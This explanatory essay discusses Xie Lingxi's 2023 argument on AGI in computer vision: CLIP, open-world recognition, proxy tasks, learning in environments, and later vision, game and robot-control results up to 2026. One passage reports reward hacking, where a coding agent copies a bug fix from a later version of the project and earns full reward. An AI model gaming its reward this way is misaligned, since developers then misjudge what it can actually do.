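# Xie Lingxi on Artificial General Intelligence after ChatGPT

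## Who Xie Lingxi is and what he means by AGI

Xie Lingxi (谢凌曦), who signs his English-language papers Lingxi Xie, is a Chinese researcher in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that interprets images and video. In 2023 he worked at the technology company Huawei, where he helped develop Pangu-Weather, an AI system that forecasts weather worldwide. That June he was the lead author of a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, an algorithm that can do any intellectual task a person or an animal can do. He and his co-authors asked why computer vision had nothing like ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

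Xie also has a reputation for doubting that AGI is near, and for saying so on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Chinese-language searches found neither his posts there nor reposts signed with his name. The main evidence for his views is therefore the paper *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, June 2023). He wrote it with six Huawei colleagues, so its arguments are theirs as much as his.

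### From photographs to the weather

Some of the thinking in that paper goes back to at least 2021, when Xie, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *What Is Considered Complete for Visual Recognition?* that a vision system is complete when it recognises everything in an image that a human can. They judged existing systems to be far from that. Most of those systems learned from hand-labelled pictures, and the authors thought it very unlikely that more labelling would close the gap. All five also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

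Xie and colleagues proposed instead to train a network by compression. An encoder squeezes a photograph into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from that list. A network that manages this with very few numbers must have picked up the patterns that recur in images, including ones nobody has labelled. The difficulty is in scoring the rebuilt picture. If the photograph shows a zebra on grass, blurring the grass might change the pixels as much as blurring the stripes, but only blurring the stripes spoils the picture of the zebra. Xie and colleagues wanted a score that captured this difference, but they could find no standard for deciding which parts of an image matter more. They suspected that this question led to the core difficulty of visual recognition, and they acknowledged that their 2021 proposal was incomplete without an answer.

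Tang, Xie and colleagues (2023) later tackled the same gap from another side in *Visual Recognition by Request*. They broke recognition into small tasks that they called requests, aiming to match the human ability to look at a scene in as much detail as one likes.

Xie's most prominent work is on weather forecasting. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presented Pangu-Weather in *Nature* in July 2023, eight months after a first version, *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Kaifeng Bi is the first author of the *Nature* paper and Xie the second of six, all at Huawei Cloud in Shenzhen. Bi, Xie, Xiaotao Gu and Qi Tian also co-wrote the paper on AGI.

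Computer vision methods can be applied to weather because a weather map, like a photograph, is a grid of numbers. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a 2026 paper on a newer forecasting system, notes that AI weather models typically take their network designs from computer vision. Pangu-Weather adapts one such design, the Swin transformer, by adding height as a third dimension.

Conventional forecasting solves the equations of atmospheric physics step by step on a supercomputer. Pangu-Weather learned instead from 39 years of hourly reanalysis data (reconstructions of past weather). Bi and colleagues trained four networks to predict the state of the atmosphere 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead from a given starting state, and chained them for longer forecasts. Errors build up with each step, so the system always takes the longest step that fits. A 56-hour forecast, for example, uses the 24-hour network twice, the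 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice.

Pangu-Weather's five-day forecasts had an average error of 296.7 on a standard measure of the pressure pattern in the middle atmosphere, against 333.7 for the main system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It was also more than 10,000 times faster. For 88 tropical cyclones from 2018, its five-day forecasts misplaced the eye by an average of 196 kilometres, against 272 for the European Centre's high-resolution forecast. The paper calls the cyclone comparison "somewhat unfair" because Pangu-Weather started from reanalysis data and the European Centre's forecast did not. The paper also leaves out rainfall.

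The Nature paper cites an earlier survey in which researchers agreed that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before AI could beat conventional forecasting. Bi and colleagues observed that these breakthroughs seemed to be arriving earlier than expected. Whatever his doubts about AGI, Xie is hardly a sceptic about AI in general, since he had just helped to overturn one cautious prediction about it.

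No reliable source gives his current employer. The bibliography dblp lists journal papers of his from 2025 under *Lingxi Xie*, at least two of them written with Qi Tian.

### How a chat model is made

In their 2023 paper, Xie and colleagues want computer vision to learn from the success of ChatGPT and its successors. They describe these models as being trained in two stages.

The first is pre-training. A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. After "she put the kettle on and made a pot of", a good model gives "tea" a high probability, "coffee" a lower one and "gravel" almost none. Training compares these probabilities with the word that follows in the text and adjusts the network to make that word a little more probable next time. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, this teaches the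 model a good deal. To reliably predict what follows "17 × 3 =", it has to do some arithmetic, or at least remember some, and to predict French well, it has to follow French grammar.

Text also has an advantage over images here because the right answer is already on the page. There is little need to decide how good a guess was or which parts of it matter, as there is with the zebra and the grass.

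A model fresh from pre-training is good at continuing text, which is different from being helpful. Someone who pastes in a long letter and asks for a shorter version may get several more paragraphs of the letter. The second stage, instruction fine-tuning, deals with this. Developers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples in which a request comes with a suitable response, and the model learns to treat what a person types as something to carry out. (OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers.)

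The result is a single model that translates, summarises or writes code, depending on what the user asks. The 2023 paper calls this unification, meaning that one model handles many tasks and users request them all in the same way, and sets it as the next important goal for computer vision. Vision researchers had mostly built a separate system for each task.

### AGI as the pursuit of reward

Xie and colleagues start with the usual description of AGI, an algorithm that can do any intellectual task that humans or animals can. They then restate it in terms of reinforcement learning, the part of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

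The definition has an agent, meaning an algorithm that acts, and an environment for it to act in, which could be a kitchen, a video game or a conversation. At each step t the agent observes a state, s_t, and chooses an action, a_t. Its rule for choosing is its policy, π. Each choice earns a reward, r(s_t, a_t), which is a number that says how well that step went. Over T steps the total is

R = Σ r(s_t, a_t), summed from t = 1 to t = T,

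and the agent's goal is the policy that makes the expected value of R, its average over everything that chance might throw up, as large as possible.

For a robot whose job is to fetch a cup, the states are what its camera shows, the actions are its movements, and the reward might be 1 when the cup reaches the table and 0 until then. Opening a cupboard earns no reward, but it changes what the robot sees next, and a good policy opens the cupboard when doing so helps the robot earn the reward later.

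Labelling photographs is a special case of the general problem. The program is given one picture, s_1, and outputs one answer, a_1, such as "cat". The reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The task then ends, so T = 1 and the sum has a single term, R = r(s_1, a_1). The expected value of R is the probability of a correct label. A program that labels 900 pictures out of 1,000 correctly has an average reward of 0.9, which vision researchers would report as 90% accuracy. This case is very easy in one respect, because the program's answer does not change the next picture.

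A system can take many steps without affecting its environment. Pangu-Weather runs its networks five times to forecast 56 hours ahead, using each forecast as the input to the next, but its forecasts don't change the weather. Much of the 2023 paper's argument about vision depends on the difference between such a system and an agent whose actions change its situation.

The formula alone does not distinguish AGI from narrower systems. A chess program also maximises expected reward, and a thermostat does too if r is chosen suitably. The generality comes from the part of the definition written in words, which requires one algorithm to handle the whole range of tasks that people and animals can. That part also provides the only standard for success, since the formula does not specify how much reward is enough. Two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a system meets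 it, depending on which tasks they tried and how well they expected it to do.

A footnote leaves consciousness out of the definition. AGI is defined only by what a system can do, so a machine with no inner experience could qualify.

### What the authors made of GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the strongest chat model the authors could assess. They saw large progress towards AGI in the world of text, and even a "spark" of AGI itself, but they also found that GPT-4 invented facts and made mistakes in logic.

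One of their tests was a well-known puzzle. Alex, Ben and Cody are a knight, a knave and a spy, in some order. The knight always tells the truth, the knave always lies, and the spy may do either. Alex says that Cody is the knave. Ben says that Alex is the knight. Cody says, "I am the spy." Who is who?

Alex is the knight. Cody can't be, because a knight who claimed to be the spy would be lying. Ben can't be either, because his statement would then be true and Alex would also be a knight, but there is only one. Since Alex is the knight, his statement is true, so Cody is the knave and Ben is the spy. The other two statements are consistent with this, because Cody is lying when he claims to be the spy, and Ben is telling the truth, which a spy can do.

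GPT-4 got this puzzle wrong. Solving it takes only a few steps, but each depends on the one before, and an answer can sound sensible while contradicting one of the three statements. Even in 2023, a single failure was weak evidence about how often the model reasoned badly, though it did show that the model could write fluently while reasoning incorrectly. It is very weak evidence about AI today, since later models solve puzzles of this kind without trouble. Anyone using the 2023 paper to argue against AGI arriving soon will have to rely on its other arguments.

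Xie and colleagues also name three general obstacles to AGI: the complexity of the world's data, the complexity of human intelligence, and the lack of a theory of how intelligence arises. The last is probably the weakest reason to expect delay, because OpenAI built GPT-4 without such a theory. Lacking one does make progress hard to predict, but progress could be faster or slower than expected, since nobody can say with much confidence which missing ability will be difficult. The complexity of human intelligence is a stronger reason, though a vague one. People plan, remember, improvise and work out what others want, often in the same task, and a system that does well at one of these may do badly at another.

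The complexity of the data is the obstacle closest to Xie's own field. An easy explanation of why vision had fallen behind language is that images are more complicated signals than text. The authors accepted that this might be part of the answer but wanted more concrete reasons.

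## Recognising what a system was not trained on

For a long time, a vision system could recognise only the things on the list of labels it was trained on. A network trained on pictures labelled "cat" and "dog" has to label an otter as one or the other. Xie and colleagues call this a closed world. In open-world recognition, a system can recognise anything that a person can name, whether or not it was on the list.

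### How CLIP matches a picture to a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made open-world recognition much easier. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. All the embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare an image with a text. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. As *Knowledge-Aware Prompt Tuning for Generalizable Vision-Language Models* (2023) explains, training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), likens each training step to a labelling task with 32,768 classes and one picture per class.

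CLIP can then label a new picture in four steps:

1. The user lists some candidates, such as cat, dog and kettle, and puts each into a sentence: "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on.
2. The text network turns each sentence into an embedding, w_i, and the image network turns the picture into an embedding, x.
3. The program computes the similarity between x and each w_i, which is higher the more closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
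4. It converts the similarities into probabilities and picks the candidate with the highest.

The formula for the last step is

p(i) = exp(sim(x, w_i)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, w_j)/τ), summed over all candidates j.

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If τ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.30 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", with no other candidates, "cat" gets a probability of over 99%. A full sentence works better than the bare word because, as *CHiLS* (2023) points out, CLIP learned from captions and the sentence resembles a caption.

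CLIP's users can write their own labels instead of relying on ones a developer chose in advance. Someone who wants to find Siberian huskies can add "a photo of a Siberian husky" to the list without training the model further. But the user has to supply the right name. If the list contains only cats and dogs, CLIP will divide all the probability between them even when the picture shows an otter.

Words are also a clumsy way to pick out one object among many similar ones. To single out one person in a crowd, a user might have to describe the person's jacket, the car behind them and what they are doing. Touching the person in the picture is quicker and less ambiguous.

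### Open-world is not the same as zero-shot

Zero-shot recognition means recognising a concept that had no examples in the training data. Xie and colleagues describe a case where this could really happen. A model that has learned from pictures labelled "dog", "cat" and "dog's head", but from none labelled "cat's head", might still work out what a cat's head is by combining the concepts it has. They considered such cases special and thought it unclear whether, in general, deep learning could recognise unseen concepts at all.

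In their view, most apparent zero-shot success came from concepts the model had already seen in pre-training. A researcher might remove every zebra from a small training set, build a system on top of CLIP, and find that it still recognises zebras. But CLIP's 400 million training examples may well include zebras, with captions that name them. They therefore preferred the term "open-world", which implies nothing about what the model had or hadn't encountered.

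Later evidence supports them. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared models' accuracy on a concept with how often that concept appeared in their pre-training data. Steady gains in accuracy required exponentially more examples. For example, if going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five points, the next five require going to 10,000. Accuracy was much lower for concepts that never appeared.

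This matters for predictions about AGI, though not for someone who only wants to find zebras. A system that needs many examples of each thing will do badly at anything new.

### Why vision lagged behind language

The authors argue more broadly that vision is the larger problem because it includes language. They say that vision researchers still built separate systems for separate tasks, and that five lines of research aimed at unification had not produced a general system.

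The argument that vision includes language is that people read by first recognising characters and then understanding the contents, so an AGI in vision should have every ability of an AGI in language. The authors infer that vision models should be orders of magnitude larger than language models. But only recognising the characters is vision. Someone who knows the Latin alphabet can make out every letter of a Finnish newspaper without understanding a word, and a blind person can follow a novel by ear or touch. A machine that did everything people do with their eyes would have to understand text, but it could learn most of that understanding from text.

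Some of what models learn from text also seems hard to learn from ordinary pictures. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested this with 15,455 analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". They took a model's embedding for France, subtracted the one for Paris, added the one for London, and checked whether the UK was among the ten concepts, out of 746, closest to the result. All the text models passed on more than 75% of the analogies, while the vision models, whose embeddings came from averaging several photographs of each concept, all passed on fewer than 45%.

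Pictures also contain much that text leaves out. *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara et al., 2026) collects the positions of 21 researchers. Two of them, Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu, note that much of how the physical world behaves, such as how dough responds to a rolling pin, has not been written down. So vision and language overlap, but each holds information the other lacks.

Another contributor, Zhuang Liu, offers a better reason to expect vision to be hard. People have already summarised experience in words, but a vision system has to work out for itself which details to keep. Liu guesses that some visual abilities may need 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much computing and data processing as language pre-training. That would support the authors' expectation about size without relying on the claim about reading.

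In 2023 the description of separate systems was accurate. A typical object detector, for example, combined a network that had learned to label images with extra parts designed for locating objects, and those parts were of little use for writing captions. Xie and colleagues saw a weakness in each of the five attempts to do better:

- Open-world recognition lets people ask for anything by name, but words struggle to pick out one object among many alike.
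- Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever region a user points to, relied so heavily on colour that it might cut an arm off at the edge of a sleeve, and it had probably become too specialised to be good at naming things.
- Generalised visual encoding puts the answers to different tasks into one format, but this might be little better than training on several unrelated tasks at once.
- Vision guided by language models breaks a question into steps and calls a vision program for each, but the answer is still wrong if that program misses a small or half-hidden object.
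- Multimodal dialogue lets people chat about a picture, but it inherits the difficulty of pointing with words.

These are fair criticisms of young methods. Segment Anything was about two months old at the time. The list of what nobody had yet done is weak evidence about how long doing it would take.

### The decline of proxy tasks

Vision researchers measured progress with proxy tasks, fixed tests that stand in for general ability. The best known is ImageNet, in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The best accuracy rose from under 50% before AlexNet, the deep network that won the 2012 competition, to over 90% by 2023. Xie and colleagues wrote that the proxy tasks were "dying".

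Part of their complaint is that many new methods started from an accuracy of around 85% and added about half a point. That is 250 of the 50,000 pictures researchers normally use for testing, and implementation tricks could account for more of the gain than the new idea. This is hard to dispute, and it means a small improvement on ImageNet is weak evidence for the idea behind it.

They also argued that chasing higher scores could now lead researchers away from AGI. Almost any improvement in labelling was progress while systems were weak, but once they were strong, the easiest way to raise scores further was to specialise. Language research had already avoided this problem, since GPT could translate or pick out names on request and few people still built systems for those jobs alone. The argument depends on a trade-off between being general and scoring well. If a general model could match the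 specialists on their own tests, those tests would be less misleading than the authors feared.

### General vision models in 2026

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) built such a model, Vision Banana, from Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro. They continued its training on its original data, mixed with a small amount of vision-task data, and had it give every answer as a picture. When asked to mark the skateboards in pure yellow, Vision Banana paints them yellow, and a simple program collects the yellow pixels. For distances, it uses a colour scale that a program can convert back into metres. One author tested it on a phone photograph taken near a temple in Kyoto. The model estimated the distance to one point as 13.71 metres, while Google Maps gave 12.87.

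SenseNova-Vision, from the Chinese company SenseTime, can also answer in text. In *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) built it from an existing model that handles both text and images, and converted the training data for many vision tasks into instructions and responses. The model writes object positions as coordinates, draws outlines and distances as images, and combines the two when a task needs both.

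Higher scores are better in every row of this table, though the scales differ between tasks.

| Model | Task | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Banana | Labelling every pixel of a street scene | 69.9 | SAM 3 (a later Segment Anything model): 65.2; SegMan-L, which trained on this dataset: 84.2 |
| Vision Banana | Estimating distances, average of four datasets | 92.9 | Depth Anything 3: 91.8 |
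| Vision Banana with Gemini | Outlining every object that fits a phrase | 47.5 | OWLv2: 24.6; SAM 3, which trained on this dataset: 54.1 |
| SenseNova-Vision | Finding objects in crowded scenes | 66.8 | LocateAnything: 58.7 |
| SenseNova-Vision | Dividing a whole scene into labelled objects and surfaces | 48.8 | PSALM: 55.9 |
| SenseNova-Vision | Working out camera positions from several photographs | 77.3 | Depth Anything 3: 89.6 |

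Both models do well across tasks that used to need separate systems, though specialised systems still do better on some of them. Becoming more general also did little harm to the models' earlier abilities. In human comparisons, people preferred Vision Banana's pictures to the original generator's 53.5% of the time. SenseNova-Vision fell from 83.3 to 79.0 on a test of image understanding and rose slightly on one of image generation. Vision Banana relied on Gemini, Google's chat model, to check whether an object was in the picture and to turn harder requests into plain descriptions.

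This achieves much of the unification that Xie and colleagues wanted. It also weakens their case against proxy tasks, since one model can now be general and score well on them. They had expected a general system to do the old tasks on request, but only after learning by acting in a world, which neither of these models did.

SenseNova-Vision also bears on two of their doubts. Han and colleagues replaced the usual description of an object with a pair of coordinates, typed as text, and the model outlined the right object among neighbours of the same kind. It had never trained on that form of request, but it had learned coordinates from detection and outlining from segmentation, and it combined them, much as a model might arrive at "cat's head". So text can pick out a particular object after all, and training on several tasks at once can produce an ability that none of them taught alone. However,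 the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no success rate.

*Visual General Intelligence*, published in August 2026, treats general vision as an unsolved problem. Robert Geirhos, the only contributor from Google DeepMind, writes that no common framework has yet unified vision as language models unified language research. He expects video generators to do it, and points out that Google's Veo 3 can already find edges, outline objects and solve simple mazes without training for those tasks. Kataoka and colleagues conclude that the important components exist but that nobody has integrated them into a general system that keeps adapting. The paper reports no new experiments, so these are informed opinions.

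### Tests with unfamiliar concepts

None of these scores shows that a model can recognise something truly new. Gabeur and colleagues describe many of their results as "zero-shot transfer", but they mean only that the model did not train on the test's own training data. An image generator that can draw a street has certainly learned from pictures of cars. Xie and colleagues warned in 2023 against confusing this kind of transfer with recognising something new.

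A proper test has to keep the concept out of training. Gideoni and colleagues kept concepts such as pizza and umbrellas out of only one stage of training. They took a vision network and a language network that had each already learned these concepts, and trained a connection between them on captioned pictures that left the concepts out. A small model that matched pictures to text recognised them 3.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% with the full data. A larger model that answers questions about images, with 7 billion parameters, recognised them 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3%. It described a pizza as a round pie with a crust and mistook an umbrella for a colourful kite.

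These models failed even though the vision half had learned from pictures of the concept and the language half had learned the word. They lacked only examples connecting the two. The paper predicts that the problem will persist in bigger models, because pictures and text contain different information. Its results leave some room for doubt, since a small captioning model scored only 1.2% without the concepts, far below the 7-billion-parameter model, and both models are tiny by 2026 standards.

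*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 CLIP-type models on 560 unusual concepts. No model reached 80% recognition on the full set of pictures or 60% on a harder subset. On the harder pictures, the average was 48.4% for models from 2022, 41.1% for those from 2023 and 52.4% for those from 2025, so newer models were not reliably better. The test is strict, because a model gets credit only if the similarity between picture and phrase exceeds a threshold that few ordinary pictures reach. Luo and colleagues chose the harder pictures because an early CLIP model matched them poorly to their names, and they tested no chat models. They also didn't check what was in each model's training data, so their results are about open-world recognition and can't settle the zero-shot question.

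Inventing a concept is the surest way to find one that no model has trained on. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) created 90 visual concepts and made up to 20 increasingly altered versions of each object. They introduced the concepts to five models and compared the models' use of the new names with 2,400 human judgments. Because the models saw each concept first, this tests quick learning. The models had trouble when a new concept contradicted what they had learned in pre-training, and they kept applying its name to altered objects after people had stopped.

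## Learning by acting in a world

A typical vision system in 2023 learned from pictures that people had taken and labelled for it. An animal learns to see while moving about, and what it sees next depends on what it does. Xie and colleagues thought this difference was the essential reason why vision had no equivalent of ChatGPT. Their argument has four steps:

1. AGI means earning as much reward as possible in an environment.
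2. GPT succeeded in the world of text because chat gave it an environment. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the user's feedback is the reward.
3. Vision has nothing similar. Its researchers sample the world instead, by collecting pictures and labelling them.
4. Vision therefore needs environments in which a system can learn by acting.

Xie and coauthors regard setting up the chat environment as GPT's most important insight. In a world made only of text, any task can be written as a conversation, so one environment is enough for all of them.

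Labelled pictures cover much less, because the labels record what a researcher expects an agent to need. A dataset may mark every chair in a kitchen, but a robot holding a hot pan needs to know which surfaces are flat, empty and heatproof, and probably nobody labelled those properties.

The definition of AGI adds little to the case for learning by acting in an environment, because it describes what a system achieves there and doesn't specify how the system learned. A system might learn mostly from recordings and then act well. The case therefore depends heavily on whether GPT succeeded because it acted in an environment.

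### Real kitchens and simulated ones

In the 1970s, the vision scientist David Marr already held that vision programs should build a model of the world and learn by interacting with it. Xie and co-authors say the field labelled pictures instead because both ways of providing an environment have a serious drawback.

A robot that learns in a real kitchen trains under realistic conditions, but it breaks plates, may hurt someone and can practise no faster than real time. Cost and safety had confined such training to small projects, such as teaching a robot arm to grasp objects. In a simulation nothing breaks and a thousand copies can run at once, but what the agent learns may not carry over to the real world. Xie and co-authors worry that the behaviour of other agents, as well as the graphics, may be unrealistic. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a robot may learn to walk straight at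 people.

Existing simulators made different compromises. Habitat offered more than 200 scans of real places. ProcTHOR could generate unlimited rooms by randomly arranging a stock of 3D objects. But Xie and colleagues reported that the gains from adding ProcTHOR rooms could level off quickly, both for acting and for recognising things. A likely reason is that later rooms contain much the same furniture as earlier ones. Language models had kept improving as they grew and trained on more text, and the researchers saw the lack of a similar trend here as a major challenge.

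### The proposed pipeline

Their proposal, which they call an "imaginary pipeline", starts with building many realistic environments that offer plenty to do.

Next comes pre-training. The agent explores and learns to predict the frames it will see. A language model predicts from the text so far, p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), but the agent also has to take account of what it does:

p(s_{t+1} | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_t).

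An agent that has seen many recordings of lamps lit in the evening could predict well when lamps are on without knowing what switches do. If it can also press a switch at noon and leave it alone at dusk, it can separate the effect of the switch from the effect of the time of day.

The last stage is instruction fine-tuning, in which people teach the agent to carry out tasks. Xie and his co-authors conjecture that this stage would need orders of magnitude more instruction data than chatbots did, because an agent can move, handle objects and talk. They suggest starting with simple tasks such as fetching, and switching off some kinds of interaction until the models are stronger.

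The formula doesn't require the agent to choose its own actions. A recording of somebody else driving a robot, with every command logged, would also show which actions led to which frames. But such recordings tend to lack the agent's own mistakes and ways to recover from them.

### Buying a cup of coffee

In Xie's example, an agent is told "Buy me a cup of coffee". It has to move around safely, find the coffee bar, talk to the assistant and pick up the cup. It must track the people walking near it to avoid collisions, recognise a coffee bar it has never visited, and later tell its own coffee from the other things on the counter. The agent would learn tracking and recognition together because it couldn't complete the errand without them, and researchers could then get the usual outputs from it with a suitable prompt.

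An agent rewarded only for delivering the coffee would learn very slowly. If an untrained agent had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of the four parts of the task by luck, it would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts and learn almost nothing from the rest. This is a good reason to pre-train the agent first, since predicting frames gives it something to learn at every step.

The agent may also find a shortcut, such as turning left at the entrance because the coffee bar is always there, instead of learning to recognise a coffee bar. Only varied environments rule this out, which makes the levelling off with ProcTHOR more worrying. And an agent that only buys coffee doesn't need to learn what an otter looks like, so the range of tasks would have to be enormous for it to learn general recognition as a by-product.

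### Did GPT learn by interacting?

The claim about chat is the weakest part of the argument. Xie and co-authors contrast their pre-training with GPT's by noting that in language "the pre-trained text corpus remains unchanged". GPT's outputs therefore had no effect on what it saw next during its largest stage of training. Instruction fine-tuning on written examples was much the same, because the model learned to imitate answers in a fixed collection. Training on people's ratings used the model's own answers, but one round can consist of a prompt, an answer and a score. If the whole answer counts as one action, then T = 1 and the task is close to labelling a photograph.

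GPT-4 is therefore better evidence that a system can learn a lot about a world from records of it. The obvious lesson for vision would be to train on more pictures and video. General vision models such as Vision Banana have since improved a lot without acting in any environment.

The contrast between text and pictures is still partly valid, because people write about what they were trying to do and whether it worked. A cook who has burned the milk may add a warning to the recipe, while a silent video shows the milk and the stove but not the reason for turning down the heat. Interaction could matter more for vision because images and video leave out so much of this information.

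The best defence of the claim about chat is that models learned from feedback what they could not learn from predicting text. A model that only predicts text learns to continue it as people would, including their errors. Lin Junyang describes what changed in *林俊旸离职后首发长文* ("Lin Junyang's first long essay since leaving"), published in March 2026, three weeks after he announced his departure from Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. He writes that reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic can "optimize for correctness rather than plausibility". A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely, even if nobody has written them down. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early models of this type.

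This supports Xie and colleagues on the value of reward, but training with reward doesn't require much of an environment. An algebra problem, for example, doesn't change while the model works on it. Lin similarly writes that training for reasoning could treat the environment as a "static verifier", whereas an agent has to act, observe the result and revise its plan.

### Worlds made of software

Lin expected training to move on to agents and wrote that the object of training was now the model together with its environment. His environments include web browsers, terminals and search engines. He wants them to have qualities such as realism, coverage and rich feedback, which are similar to those on the 2023 list.

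Lin adds resistance to cheating, which Xie and colleagues don't discuss. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might find the fix in a later version of the same project. It would get full reward for looking up the answer, and its developers might mistake this for skill. Lin calls such reward hacking the hardest challenge in training agents, and the problem grows as agents get better tools.

Software largely avoids the choice between real and simulated training. A copy of a terminal behaves like any other terminal, and a crash in it needn't hurt anyone. That may be part of why AI agents became good at programming before housework. However, Lin points out that training has to wait while the agent's programs run, which leaves expensive chips idle.

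The physical world has no such convenient copy, but a model that generates environments might be a substitute. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive worlds for users to explore. The company also offers robot models, such as those in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). Generated worlds could be far more varied than ProcTHOR's rooms, though a shortage of rooms was never ProcTHOR's problem. An agent practising in a generated kitchen would learn whatever physics the generator had learned, including its errors. Researchers would need to show that practising there made a robot better in a real kitchen.

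### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests whether an AI can learn by acting. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

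The 99.9% score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and its best score was 62.7%. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With this harness, the model scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one.

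GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and on 96% of levels the model needed fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the state of the game, such as "extend8 to3" for a step in a plan. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for frontier models.

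OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits this result to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so we can't tell how much of it came from training in environments. ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

GPT-6 Astra learned these games without changing its network. The rules it discovered were in its notes and the running conversation, and without those it would have to rediscover them. Training in environments changes the network before release, while continued learning would keep changing it with experience after release. Xie and colleagues argue for training in environments, and their pipeline ends with fine-tuning. A critic who objects that released models don't keep learning is raising a separate problem, which could remain even if the whole pipeline worked.

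### Robots that imitate

Much of the recent progress in robotics came from imitation. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that somebody does a task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, then trains a model on the recordings. Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras and more demonstrations, though the roboticist had expected both tasks to require a sense of force.

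These robots learn from actions and their consequences, but a person chose the actions. Xie and colleagues asked for more than this, but it has been enough for robots to learn skills that an expert thought were out of reach.

Factory work is becoming possible too. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running the model picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the production line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. A second model kept track of the overall job. The report says Google DeepMind had not disclosed the number of trials or how fast the robots worked.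 A 4% failure rate could still mean frequent stoppages on a busy line.

### Language models that control robots

General-purpose language models have overtaken systems built to control robots on some measures. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every such system in its index. Playground, which offers to evaluate companies' models, also notes that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

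In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

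Real robots are harder, though progress there is also fast. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, running each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The newer model spread out a T-shirt, which AI models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

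These results count against the strongest reading of the 2023 argument, that a system must learn to see and act in a world-sized visual environment before it can do general physical tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes the model controlling eight real robots without task- or robot-specific training. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. When a gripper blocked its view of a vase, it moved its free arm to give that wrist's camera a view of the opening, then put the flower in. Demonstrations rarely contain this move, because a human operator usually watches from across the room.

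Specialised training still helps. Anthropic found that earlier language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller. In a simulated test in the GPT-6 Astra study, a robot-control model alone succeeded 6.9% of the time and GPT-6 Astra alone 15.6%. Together they succeeded 25.8% of the time when GPT-6 Astra reviewed the other model's proposed movements, four at a time, and 54.2% when GPT-6 Astra was also given notes from demonstrations.

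### Making breakfast

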